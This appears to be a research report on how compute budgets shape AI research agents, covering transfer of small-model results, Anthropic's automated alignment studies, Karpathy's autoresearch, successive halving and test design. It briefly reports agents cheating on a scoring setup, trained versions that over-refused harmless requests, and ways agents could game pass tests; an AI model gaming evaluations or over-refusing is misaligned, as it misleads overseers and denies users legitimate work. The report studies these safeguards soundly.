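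There is little direct evidence about how scale affects methods for improving performance on long tasks, because the studies described here measure loss, image quality or performance on short tasks. Gundlach and colleagues say that recent advances in agents could also depend on scale, but they didn't test any. A team that wants to improve performance on long tasks therefore needs to try its method on a model that can already complete some of them, even if that model is too expensive for the agent's ordinary experiments.

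## Whether methods found on small budgets have worked on larger models

Anthropic has twice tested whether methods that agents found in short experiments work on larger models. In the first test, one method gave Claude Sonnet 4 no measurable gain. In the second, all ten methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Andrej Karpathy, who built autoresearch, also found that a gain from small experiments carried over to a somewhat larger model. The three tests show that such results can transfer over modest increases in size, but they are much weaker evidence about whether agents with larger budgets would have found something better.

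### A method that did little for Claude Sonnet 4

In an April 2026 study, Anthropic gave nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model (the teacher) labels training examples for a stronger one (the student), and the agents looked for a way to make the student better than its teacher. The problem stands in for a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

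Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. They chose this pair partly because small models allow fast experiments, and each training run took less than two hours. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. They scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

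performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 75% recovers 15 of those 20 percentage points, for a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

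Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. In the example, those scores would put the student at about 65% and 79%, respectively.

The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and some of them cheated. The best method also worked on two new tasks, checking mathematical answers and checking computer code, which is better evidence that it works. A second method worked on the mathematics but failed on the code. It relied on the untrained student's own judgement, which was much weaker for code. The models were the same size throughout, so a method can fail to transfer even without a change in model size.

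The researchers then tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and a set of comparisons between helpful answers. They didn't choose the best idea. The one they chose had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small student, and it works by correcting the teacher's labels:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, with several wordings and with the answers in both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
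2. Combine that with the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong.
3. Train the student on the corrected labels, then use its new predictions to correct them again.

If the teacher prefers answer A, the method will probably change the label when the student leans 95% towards B, but will leave it almost as it was when the student leans only 52% towards B.

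On Sonnet 4, the best version of the method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues found that the untrained model's preferences on this data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences badly, since they had the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first. A better prompt might have produced stronger preferences and a larger gain.

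The failure on Sonnet 4 can't be attributed to scale, because the model, the data and the training systems all changed at once. Anthropic also hasn't published Sonnet 4's size, so outsiders don't know how much larger it is than the 4-billion-parameter student. Running the same method on the student with the production data would separate some of these causes. If the method failed there too, the data would be a more likely cause than model size.

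The case also doesn't show that a small budget caused the failure. Showing that would have required other agents to search with larger experiments and find a method that did help Sonnet 4. The researchers conclude more broadly that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

### Ten methods on models up to 4.7 times larger

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested transfer more systematically. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs (sycophancy), and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one H200, using a model of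 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. As in the *RSIGym* results, the method's score on each benchmark was the share of the safety gap it closed. The safety gap is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so it fell to zero if even one benchmark did not improve. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

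The search was cheap. Training about 1,600 methods for half an hour each takes 800 GPU-hours, or $2,400 at the illustrative H100 price, although H200s usually rent for more. Tokens cost roughly $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Even if all ten searches had run that long, tokens and training would have cost about $12,000, excluding the cost of testing the models.

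For each failure, the researchers tested the leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen and applied the one that did best to a larger model.

| Failure | Gap closed on the small model | Small model | Larger model | Times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 67% | Phi, 3.8 billion | Olmo, 7 billion | 1.8 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | 2 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | 2 |
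| Reward hacking | 96% | Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | 2 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Olmo, 7 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 2 |
| Social bias | 60% | Olmo, 7 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 2 |
| Hallucination | 40% | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion | 2.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | Phi, 3.8 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 3.7 |
| Deception | 82% | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 9 billion | 4.5 |
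| Power seeking | 41% | Llama, 3 billion | Phi, 14 billion | 4.7 |

All ten methods still improved the larger model's score on the unseen benchmark. The trained models also generally did better than the untrained ones in Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI holds adversarial conversations with another and a judge rates how badly it behaves. In four of the ten cases, the larger model came from a different developer, so those gains didn't depend only on a quirk of the original model.

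The methods probably succeeded partly because most of them build training examples from the model's own answers, so a larger model produces new examples suited to itself. The increases in size were also modest. Six of the ten larger models were at most about twice the size of the small ones, and none exceeded the tenfold range in which the scaling studies described earlier found small experiments most reliable.

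The test compared each method only with doing nothing. It shows that the chosen methods still help on the larger models, but a rejected method might have helped more there, as happens when two scaling curves cross. The researchers would have had to try some of the rejected methods on the larger models to find out.

A method can also fail to carry over to other benchmarks. In a separate experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, three teams of agents each worked towards a single benchmark. All three improved their results on their own benchmark, but on benchmarks they hadn't seen, their winning methods made almost no difference on average, even though the model was the same size. A method that disappoints on a larger model may have the same problem, and testing it on more benchmarks at the small size would reveal that for much less money.

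The later part of a search also seemed to bring little benefit outside the benchmarks. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri's ten-point scale, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference within the noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search may have learned all it can from the benchmarks, or that small models and 30-minute training runs may leave little room for anything better. They tested only four methods for each of two failures, so slow, steady improvement is also possible.

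Twenty-eight human safety researchers had up to eight hours per idea to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts.

### Searching on the large model itself

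The August study also let agents experiment directly on much larger models. Twelve agents worked for a week on GLM-4-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each agent had eight H100s of its own:

12 agents × 8 GPUs × 168 hours = 16,128 GPU-hours

At the illustrative price, each run cost about $48,000, not counting tokens or the GPUs that scored the results. Agents on the smaller model submitted 340 trained versions that could be scored, averaging 47 GPU-hours each, while agents on the larger model submitted 227, averaging 71 GPU-hours each. In the main experiment, each method got half a GPU-hour.

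These agents had to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, as measured by a Petri audit. The score was the average improvement among the behaviours that improved, multiplied by the share that improved. A method that closed 40% of the gap on five behaviours and did nothing for the other five would score 20%. The best acceptable versions scored 21.6% on the 32-billion-parameter model and 38.7% on the 72-billion-parameter one. Other versions scored higher, mostly by refusing harmless requests more often, and the researchers rejected them.

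Agents can therefore do useful work on models of this size when they have the GPUs. But they searched on the large models from the start, so the runs don't test whether a method found on a small model would have worked on a large one. The scores also can't be compared directly with those in the main experiment, because they use a different measure. Applying some of the 30-minute methods to the same 72-billion-parameter model would have shown whether the more expensive search was worth the money.

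About $23,000 of that money brought no improvement. On the 72-billion-parameter model, the best version came 80 hours before the end, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it. Those 80 hours used 7,680 GPU-hours.

In the most realistic test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 is the weaker of the two models on a general capability index. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

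The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure, but that procedure has to prepare a model for far more than ten kinds of failure. Sonnet 5 also worked directly towards the Petri score used in the comparison. The result is impressive for the ten behaviours in the audit but provides little evidence about others.

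Unlike the agents in the main experiment, Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, a restriction the researchers imposed to keep each attempt quick and cheap. On sycophancy, the best result had fallen from 26.4% of the gap to between 4.5% and 6% when they restricted agents to ordinary training on examples. Allowing one more training technique raised it to 18.7%. This comparison covers one failure and one small model, with a single run of each kind, but it suggests that the restriction could have ruled out better solutions for Opus 4.8.

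None of these experiments covered failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. A failure that takes three days to appear couldn't be observed within the 48-hour search, let alone within 30 minutes of training. Chen and colleagues expect progress on such failures to be slower for this reason. They also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of frontier training.

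### Karpathy's five-minute experiments

Karpathy's autoresearch applies the same idea to the initial training of a language model. The agent may edit one file, which contains the model's design, optimizer and training code. Every run lasts five minutes, not counting start-up, and the score is the model's loss at the end. As in Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the agent keeps a change only if the score improves.

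In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent work on a small 12-layer model for about two days. According to Fortune (2026), it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. At five minutes each on one GPU, 700 runs would take about 58 GPU-hours and cost $175 at the illustrative price.

Karpathy then applied the changes to a model with 24 layers and measured how long it took to train it to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which relays his post, reports that the time fell by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, and the time fell to 1.65 hours. Some of those gains came from changes to the model's design as well as its settings.

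This is good evidence of transfer, because Karpathy had already tuned the code carefully by hand and the larger model trained for much longer than five minutes. His software makes a model wider as it gets deeper, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the parameters in those layers by about eight, a larger increase than any in Anthropic's August study. But the larger model is still tiny by current standards, and training one costs less than $100.

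The 11% is the combined effect of all 20 changes. Some may have had no effect on the larger model, or even made it worse, while others made up for it. The agent also discarded hundreds of other changes after five minutes each, and the reports don't mention anyone trying those on the larger model.

The website Garry's List praises the five-minute rule for comparing every change on equal terms, whether the agent alters the design, the optimizer or the amount of data in each step. The rule is a fair way to choose the best model that can be trained in five minutes. But it favours changes that make each training step faster, and a model that trains for weeks may gain more from better steps than from more of them.

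Another user's experience, described in an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, shows how this happens. The user ran autoresearch overnight on a rented GPU. The agent ran 40 experiments and kept nine changes that together improved the score by 5.9%. The most useful change halved the batch size, the amount of data the model processes in each step, so that more steps fitted into each five-minute run. The agent also cut the model from eight layers to seven.

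Both changes suit a five-minute run. With more time, the extra layer might have been worth keeping. The author didn't test the changes on a larger model, and another program had been silently altering one of the settings for part of the night, so this run is only an illustration.

### Whether the budget chose the question

A budget can influence research before any agent starts work. To build *Scientist World*, Lu and colleagues began with 124,816 AI papers. They removed weaker papers and those that mainly offered a theory, benchmark, dataset or single finding, which left 21,354. They then chose 1,000 using a combined rating of quality and how easily an agent could reproduce the work. Papers that needed little compute scored better.

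The agents that rebuilt the papers could then shrink the experiments, as long as the scientific question stayed the same. One paper is about whether a Transformer can train without normalization. The original work used ImageNet, and the rebuilt version uses a smaller version called ImageNet-50. The question stays the same only if normalization doesn't matter more in longer or larger runs, which the small version can't show.

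Lu and colleagues tested whether other agents could improve on the papers, using ten of the cheaper tasks. The agents beat the rebuilt method in 84% of attempts, and in 74% when they had to design a method without seeing the original. Because the rebuilt methods were scaled-down copies, these results don't show that the agents' methods would beat the original methods at the original size.

Here the collection's designers made the choice, to keep costs down. But an agent that practises on these tasks, or a team that picks its agent by these scores, will learn mostly about research that is cheap to do.

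Anthropic's August study provides evidence that budgets influence which methods agents try. Only 2 of the 1,601 methods proposed in the study relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of one GPU and about 30 minutes. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at a task, and few fit into half an hour. Companies use it heavily to train frontier models, so its near absence is a serious gap in what the agents explored.

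Wen and colleagues report that in April, ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on giving the student examples in its prompt, mostly failed because the small models weren't capable enough. They think the same ideas might work on better models. An agent that learns from such failures will reasonably stop proposing these ideas, and its record will then make them look worse than they are.

Factors other than budget also affect which methods agents try. In August, the agents working on sycophancy used the same published technique in 98% of their methods, which the researchers attributed to its dominance in the literature. Agents with far more compute might have started with the same technique. The rules also barred the agents from using a stronger model to write training data, another common approach, regardless of budget.

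It is therefore plausible that small budgets steer agents towards small questions, and the scarcity of reinforcement learning supports this. But none of these studies tested whether similar agents would propose something else if they had a longer time limit on the same problem.

### What a controlled test would vary

A controlled test would give the same agents different compute limits and then try their methods on the same larger model. Each study described so far covers only part of this. *RSIGym* gave agents $500 or $1,000, but ran each combination once and didn't try the results on a larger model. Anthropic's August study tried its methods on larger models but gave every method in the main experiment the same half hour. In *Scientist World*, the amount of compute an agent used explained almost none of the differences in score, but all the agents had the same limit and the tasks needed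 little compute.

The test should keep the total budget fixed and vary the largest single experiment an agent may run. Otherwise, a group that did better might simply have had more money. Some agents should also know that a larger model will decide the result, because an agent that expects a small-model score to count has every reason to aim for it. Three groups would be enough to separate these effects:

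| Group | Total budget | Largest experiment | Knows about the larger model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 GPU-hours | 0.5 GPU-hours | No |
| B | 400 GPU-hours | 0.5 GPU-hours | Yes |
| C | 400 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours | Yes |

A difference between groups A and B would come from what the agents were told, and a difference between B and C from the limit on each experiment. The three groups would otherwise use the same language model, instructions and starting code. To test how agents choose questions as well as methods, the instructions should set a broad goal, such as making a model better at long tasks, and let each agent decide what to investigate.

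Each agent would submit one final method before anyone saw its results on the larger model. The researchers would then spend the same amount on tuning each method on that model, since an untuned method could score poorly for reasons unrelated to the idea. Someone who didn't know which group each agent belonged to would also sort all the proposals by type. If group C proposed reinforcement learning much more often than group B, that would be direct evidence that the limit affects which methods agents propose, even if the final scores were similar.

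The researchers should also try a few of the agents' rejected methods, chosen at random, on the larger model. If some of them do better there than the methods the agents submitted, the small experiments led the agents to discard good ideas. Anthropic's two studies and Karpathy's reported test could not detect that mistake.

With five agents in each group, the search would use 6,000 GPU-hours. If one run on the larger model takes 100 GPU-hours, running the 15 submitted methods and an unchanged baseline three times each would use another 4,800, and running 15 rejected methods once each would add 1,500. The total of 12,300 GPU-hours would cost about $37,000 at the illustrative price, excluding tokens and tuning. Anthropic's week-long run on the 72-billion-parameter model used more GPU time than this whole experiment would. But with five agents per group, the experiment would detect only a large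 difference, because agents with identical budgets can get very different results.

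## Dividing a budget between small trials and confirmation runs

An agent with a fixed budget can test many ideas briefly or a few ideas at length. Brief tests favour ideas that work at small scale, while long tests leave most ideas untried. Researchers faced the same choice before language-model agents existed, when they searched for good training settings such as the learning rate. Their methods also suit an agent because they allow many small trials and still leave enough of the budget for confirmation runs, the larger runs that test whether a small-scale result holds.

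### Successive halving and Hyperband

Successive halving gives every candidate the same short run, drops the worse half, gives the rest a longer run, and repeats until one remains. Each round gets an equal share of the budget, so the runs grow longer as the candidates become fewer. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applied this existing algorithm to choosing training settings. It typically matched the accuracy of the baselines in about a tenth of the time.

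Dropping a candidate is safe once the runs are close enough to their final results. Suppose two candidates would finish with losses of 3.10 and 3.20. Once each run is less than 0.05 from its final loss, the better candidate must be ahead. But nobody knows beforehand how quickly a run will get that close. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that it is therefore never possible to prove that a candidate the algorithm dropped wasn't the best.

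The user also has to decide how many candidates to start with. Starting many short runs works well if good settings stand out early, but if they take a long time to show, it is better to start fewer and train each for longer. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids having to guess by running successive halving several times, in "brackets" that differ in the length of their first runs. One bracket starts many candidates on very short runs, and the last trains a few candidates for the full length without stopping any early. Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian optimisation methods, which use past results to choose the next settings to try.

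Both papers are about choosing settings for a given model by varying resources such as training time or the amount of data. The savings they report are good evidence that early results can guide a search, but not that the best settings will still be best on a larger model.

### Three ways to spend 100 GPU-hours

Suppose an agent has 100 GPU-hours and keeps the best quarter of its candidates after each round:

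| Round | Candidates | GPU-hours each | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 |

The total is 96 GPU-hours, or $288 at the illustrative price. The later rounds can also use larger models. At the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters, 1, 4 and 16 GPU-hours would train models of about 110, 220 and 440 million parameters.

These figures assume each round trains its models from scratch. If the survivors kept the same model size and resumed from checkpoints, the total would fall to 80 GPU-hours. However, a resumed run keeps any advantage or disadvantage from its first random seed. Its learning rate has also already decayed on a one-hour schedule, so the run may not be a fair test of longer training.

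The agent could instead run 100 one-hour trials, or six 16-hour trials. To compare the three plans, suppose that the results of 1, 4 and 16 GPU-hour runs have correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with an idea's true value at full scale. For a plan with a single round, the value of the chosen idea is then, on average:

expected value = correlation × average lead of the best of n ideas

If the quality of ideas is normally distributed, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average idea, and the best of six is about 1.3 above. The table applies the same reasoning to each round of successive halving. Its last column shows the case where the one-hour results are pure noise.

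| Plan | Ideas tried | Value of the chosen idea | Value if one-hour results are noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-hour trials | 100 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Six 16-hour trials | 6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Successive halving | 32 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

These are rough estimates that assume the errors in different rounds are independent. Successive halving does best in both columns, although its lead in the last one is too small to matter. Even if the first round gives no useful information, the agent has in effect picked eight ideas at random, and the later rounds can still find a good one.

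### When the best method starts slowly

Successive halving does much worse when early results are misleading. If two methods' curves cross, the method that would win at full scale may finish ninth or lower in the first round, and the agent never tries it again.

Some of the choices in Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week project reversed in this way. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 5.8 million parameters, their agent found that removing mixup, which trains the network on blends of two pictures, raised accuracy by 0.68 points. On CIFAR-100, with 22 million parameters, adding it back raised accuracy by 0.77 points. Two other settings also reversed. The agent had carried all three over to the larger network without checking them, and retuned only when the researchers told it to. The dataset changed along with the network, so size may not be the only cause.

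One remedy is to carry some candidates forward at random. In the example, the agent could keep the best six from the first round and add two from the other 26. A particular slow starter would then have only a 1 in 13 chance of surviving, so the random picks are more useful for checking the first-round selection. If they often beat the chosen candidates in the second round, the one-hour trial is a poor guide and the agent should lengthen it. The check uses 8 GPU-hours per search.

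Another remedy is to judge candidates by how fast they improve. Suppose method A's loss falls from 3.50 to 3.40 between the first two rounds, while B's falls from 3.60 to 3.42. A is still ahead, but if each loss falls by the same proportion again in the third round, A will reach 3.30 and B 3.25, so the agent should keep B. However, an error of 0.02 in B's second measurement would move its projected loss by almost 0.04, which is most of the predicted lead.

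This comparison needs two measurements, so it can't save a candidate that the agent drops after the first. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) describes a version of successive halving that fits a curve to each candidate's results so far and ranks candidates by their predicted result at the full budget. With several measurements from each first-round run, this method could keep a candidate that starts poorly but is improving quickly.

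For comparisons across model sizes, Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes over many similar ones. They fitted their curves to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and kept those with 134 million to check the prediction. They also propose measuring sizes near the middle less precisely, because those sizes affect the slope less, but they haven't yet tested this way of dividing a budget in practice. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) divides the budget during the search. Its algorithm predicts how the learning curves of differently sized models will continue to decide where to spend the remaining compute. The paper reports accurate scaling laws with much less compute, but the algorithm estimates the curve for one family of models and doesn't choose between research ideas.

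The third remedy is to vary the length of the first run, as Hyperband does. Hyperband's standard formula would need 136 GPU-hours for runs of 1, 4 and 16 GPU-hours, but a smaller version fits the budget:

| Bracket | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Short start | 16 for 1 hour, then 4 for 4 hours, then 1 for 16 hours | 48 |
| Medium start | 4 for 4 hours, then 1 for 16 hours | 32 |
| Long start | 1 for 16 hours | 16 |

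This plan tries 21 ideas instead of 32, and five of them are exempt from the one-hour cut. The agent could reserve those five places for ideas it expects to start slowly, such as a method that needs a larger model to work at all.

### A reserved budget for larger runs

An agent left to itself may spend its whole budget on small trials. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent spent most of its $3,000 this way. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026), a proposal for training AI systems to do research, sets aside a separate budget for attempts to disprove a result, because other work would otherwise take most of the compute. A team can do the same for confirmation runs by putting the money for them in a separate account that rejects small jobs.

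Successive halving then becomes a rule for spending authority. The agent spends freely on small trials, and a method that passes a written test unlocks the next size. Suppose a project has 1,600 GPU-hours, or $4,800 at the illustrative price:

| Stage | Largest run | Budget | What unlocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials | 5 GPU-hours | 500 GPU-hours | Nothing |
| Medium runs | 50 GPU-hours | 500 GPU-hours | A passed test at the small size |
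| Large runs | 300 GPU-hours | 600 GPU-hours | A passed test at the medium size and a person's approval |

The last stage consists of two runs, one of the new method and one of the current method. Together they cost $1,800, which is above the $1,320 approval threshold in the earlier example. The first two stages cost at most $3,000, which is the amount an agent in that example could spend between human reviews. A person therefore needs to make only one spending decision, and can base it on evidence from two sizes.

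The right size for the reserve depends on how well results from small trials transfer to larger runs. Successive halving gives each round an equal share of the budget, which is a sensible default for a team that has no record of how well its results transfer. Lourie and colleagues put far more into the largest size when they compared two Transformer designs. By their conversion between sizes, the 134-million-parameter models took about 86% of the compute.

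If no method passes the test for a confirmation run, the reserve goes unspent. The agent shouldn't be able to move it to small trials, because it would then get more money for trials whenever every method failed. The team could take the money back or relax the test. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a system in which a language model writes reinforcement-learning algorithms, relaxes the test. It allows only a fixed number of programs to move from the first level of testing to the second, and if places remain near the end, it accepts programs that would normally fail. A few such runs can be worth the money, because they show whether the test was rejecting good methods.

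After a test is passed, the agent should also have to recheck old decisions. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest labelling each finding with the model size and dataset used to establish it, and retesting the most important findings when either changes. In the table's example, the agent could run these checks on the medium budget before comparing anything new.

Some faults appear only at the larger size, so the medium and large stages need a limit on failed attempts. Modal, a company that rents out GPUs, describes an agent that entered an OpenAI contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes. The agent first tested the whole process on a tiny model, but at full size the step that compresses the model took too long. The agent raised the time limit in stages from 45 minutes to two hours, but every run still timed out, and together they used over 60 GPU-hours. It then moved the compression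 step to the GPU, and the next run finished in 52 minutes. A rule that returned the agent to small trials after two similar failures would have saved much of the GPU time spent on the failed runs.

### Who writes the test

If an agent writes its own test after seeing the results of the small trials, it can choose a measure on which its favourite method happened to do well. It is safer for a person to write one test for the whole project before the agent starts. The agent then adds its predicted result for each method, and software outside the agent runs the test and stores the result.

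Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, divide the work between two agents. The first, which can't run anything, writes a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, a plan, and a list of criteria. The second carries out the plan and has to meet the criteria. A new program replaces the current best one only if it works correctly and scores higher, whether or not it met every criterion. When a team uses the system to draft a research task, it also checks that the final evaluation uses different data from the search. Separating the two agents prevents the one that runs an experiment from rewriting the experiment's purpose afterwards, but two agents built on the same model may overlook the same problems.

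In Anthropic's August study, Chen and colleagues had each agent describe its method in a short paper before training. Software froze the paper before anyone saw a result, and any change to the code needed new approval. The papers left out results, so they wouldn't by themselves stop an agent from lowering its standard for success later. Preventing that requires including the standard in the frozen paper too.

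| Part of the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The new method against the current one, with equal tuning |
| Runs | Three of each, with fresh random seeds chosen by software |
| Pass mark | An average loss at least 0.01 lower |
| Prediction | The gain the agent expects at the next size |
| Attempts | One, unless a person allows another |

Fresh seeds matter because the best result from many trials is partly luck. If chance moves each run's loss by about 0.01, the luckiest of 32 useless changes will appear to lower the loss by about 0.02, twice the pass mark of 0.01. When software reruns that change with three fresh seeds and compares it with three runs of the current method, the change has an 11% chance of passing. A change that really lowers the loss by 0.02 passes 89% of the time.

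The limit on attempts matters just as much, because a useless change that gets five attempts has about a 44% chance of passing at least once, just as re-running an unchanged model can produce a lucky score. An agent could get around the limit by renaming the method or altering it trivially, so the software should also count all the tests in a project and raise the pass mark as the number grows.

The written prediction tests whether the agent understands how its method scales. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review of research on dividing resources, recommends fitting a rule on a limited range of sizes and testing it on others. If an agent predicts a gain of 0.03 at the medium size and gets 0.01, the method may still be useful, but the person approving the large run should expect the gain to shrink further.

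### Forecasting a result before paying for it

Even a one-hour trial is unnecessary if the agent can already predict its result. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to forecast whether a method will work, so that compute-intensive runs, such as those needed to detect failures that take days to appear, are reserved for the most promising ideas.

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested how well current models predict experiment results without special training. They collected 288 ideas for improving or worsening solutions to eight machine-learning competitions. They gave five models the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score. The best model, Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual score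 changes (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit). All five models underestimated large effects, so their forecasts are better for ranking ideas than for estimating the size of a gain. The models didn't favour their own ideas.

An R² of 0.49 is a correlation of 0.7, the same as for the 4 GPU-hour trial in the earlier example, which cost $12. A forecast costs only a few cents or dollars, but it would probably be less accurate for training language models. The researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, which created a wide range of outcomes. A working agent mostly proposes ideas that it expects to help, and these are harder to tell apart. Accuracy also varied between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 on recognising dog breeds.

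Forecasts of training experiments could also improve. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments from its runs. A simple guess is that the next score will equal the last one. The models have closed half the gap between the error of that guess and the error that chance makes unavoidable. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by October 2030.

*MLE-World* (2026) trains a language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print and whether it will crash. Its search uses the model's confidence in each prediction to decide whether to run the program. Confident predictions of a crash are the safest to act on, because the agent can fix the code before it reserves a GPU.

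Forecasts of experimental results become less reliable when an agent is trained to score well on them. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training language models. Testing every proposal could have taken over a million GPU-hours, so a second language model used records of past experiments to predict each proposal's gain. The training favoured proposals that the second model overrated, and when the records were fixed, its rankings eventually became worse than random. The researchers corrected this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the results to the records.

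The corrected system proposed better changes on average than GPT-6 Sol did when it could consult 300 real experiments, and its training data cost a third less. But about 39% of its proposals for standard language models made the model worse. Forecasts are useful for choosing which small trials to run, but they shouldn't qualify an idea for a larger run. In the 100 GPU-hour example, the agent could write 100 ideas, test the 28 with the best forecasts, and use the other four trials for ideas picked at random from the rest. Those four trials would show whether the forecasts were ruling out good ideas.

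### Savings at full scale

The most direct evidence that small runs can save money on expensive models comes from Meta. In *Predictable Scaling*, Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied recommendation models, which predict what users will click on or buy. They tested proposed changes on reduced versions with less data, smaller tables of stored values and, for the larger model, fewer layers. They then compared the predictions from these versions with full-scale runs. The reduced versions used 79% to 88% less compute.

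For the smaller of the two full-scale models, the researchers predicted the effects of 14 changes. Only six effects were larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same model, and the reduced version ranked all six correctly. For the other model, which needs about 35 times as much computation per prediction, the raw results were much less accurate. On two of its three prediction tasks, the average error was about twice the normal variation between runs. Fitting learning curves brought the error below that variation. This is strong evidence that small runs can identify the changes that matter, but it covers only 21 changes, and recommendation models differ greatly from language models.

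Wesanekar and colleagues also choose the reduced version by testing it on past changes whose full-scale effects they know. They advise rejecting it if more than 15% to 20% of those changes help in one version and hurt in the other. When the curve-fitting method's prediction for a new change is too uncertain, the method discards it and requires a full run. An agent could use both rules to decide when a confirmation run is necessary, if the team keeps its old full-scale results.

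Confirmation runs use up some of the compute that small trials save. Suppose a team has ten ideas and each small trial uses a fifth as much compute as a full-scale run. Testing all ten takes as much compute as two full-scale runs, and confirming the best two brings the total to four. The team saves 60% compared with running everything at full scale. Relying on the small trials alone would save 80%.

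Modal's agent decided for itself how to divide the compute in its search. It ran 113 experiments in 238 GPU-hours, which would cost $714 at the illustrative price. The main exploration took 68 runs on single GPUs but only about 14 GPU-hours, or 6% of the total. The agent then ran its five best designs on eight GPUs each, and their error score fell from 1.34 to 1.14. Much of that gain probably came from the extra training compute. Modal sells the service that the agent used. Its account doesn't mention any full-scale run of a design that the agent had rejected, so readers can't tell whether the small runs picked the right five.
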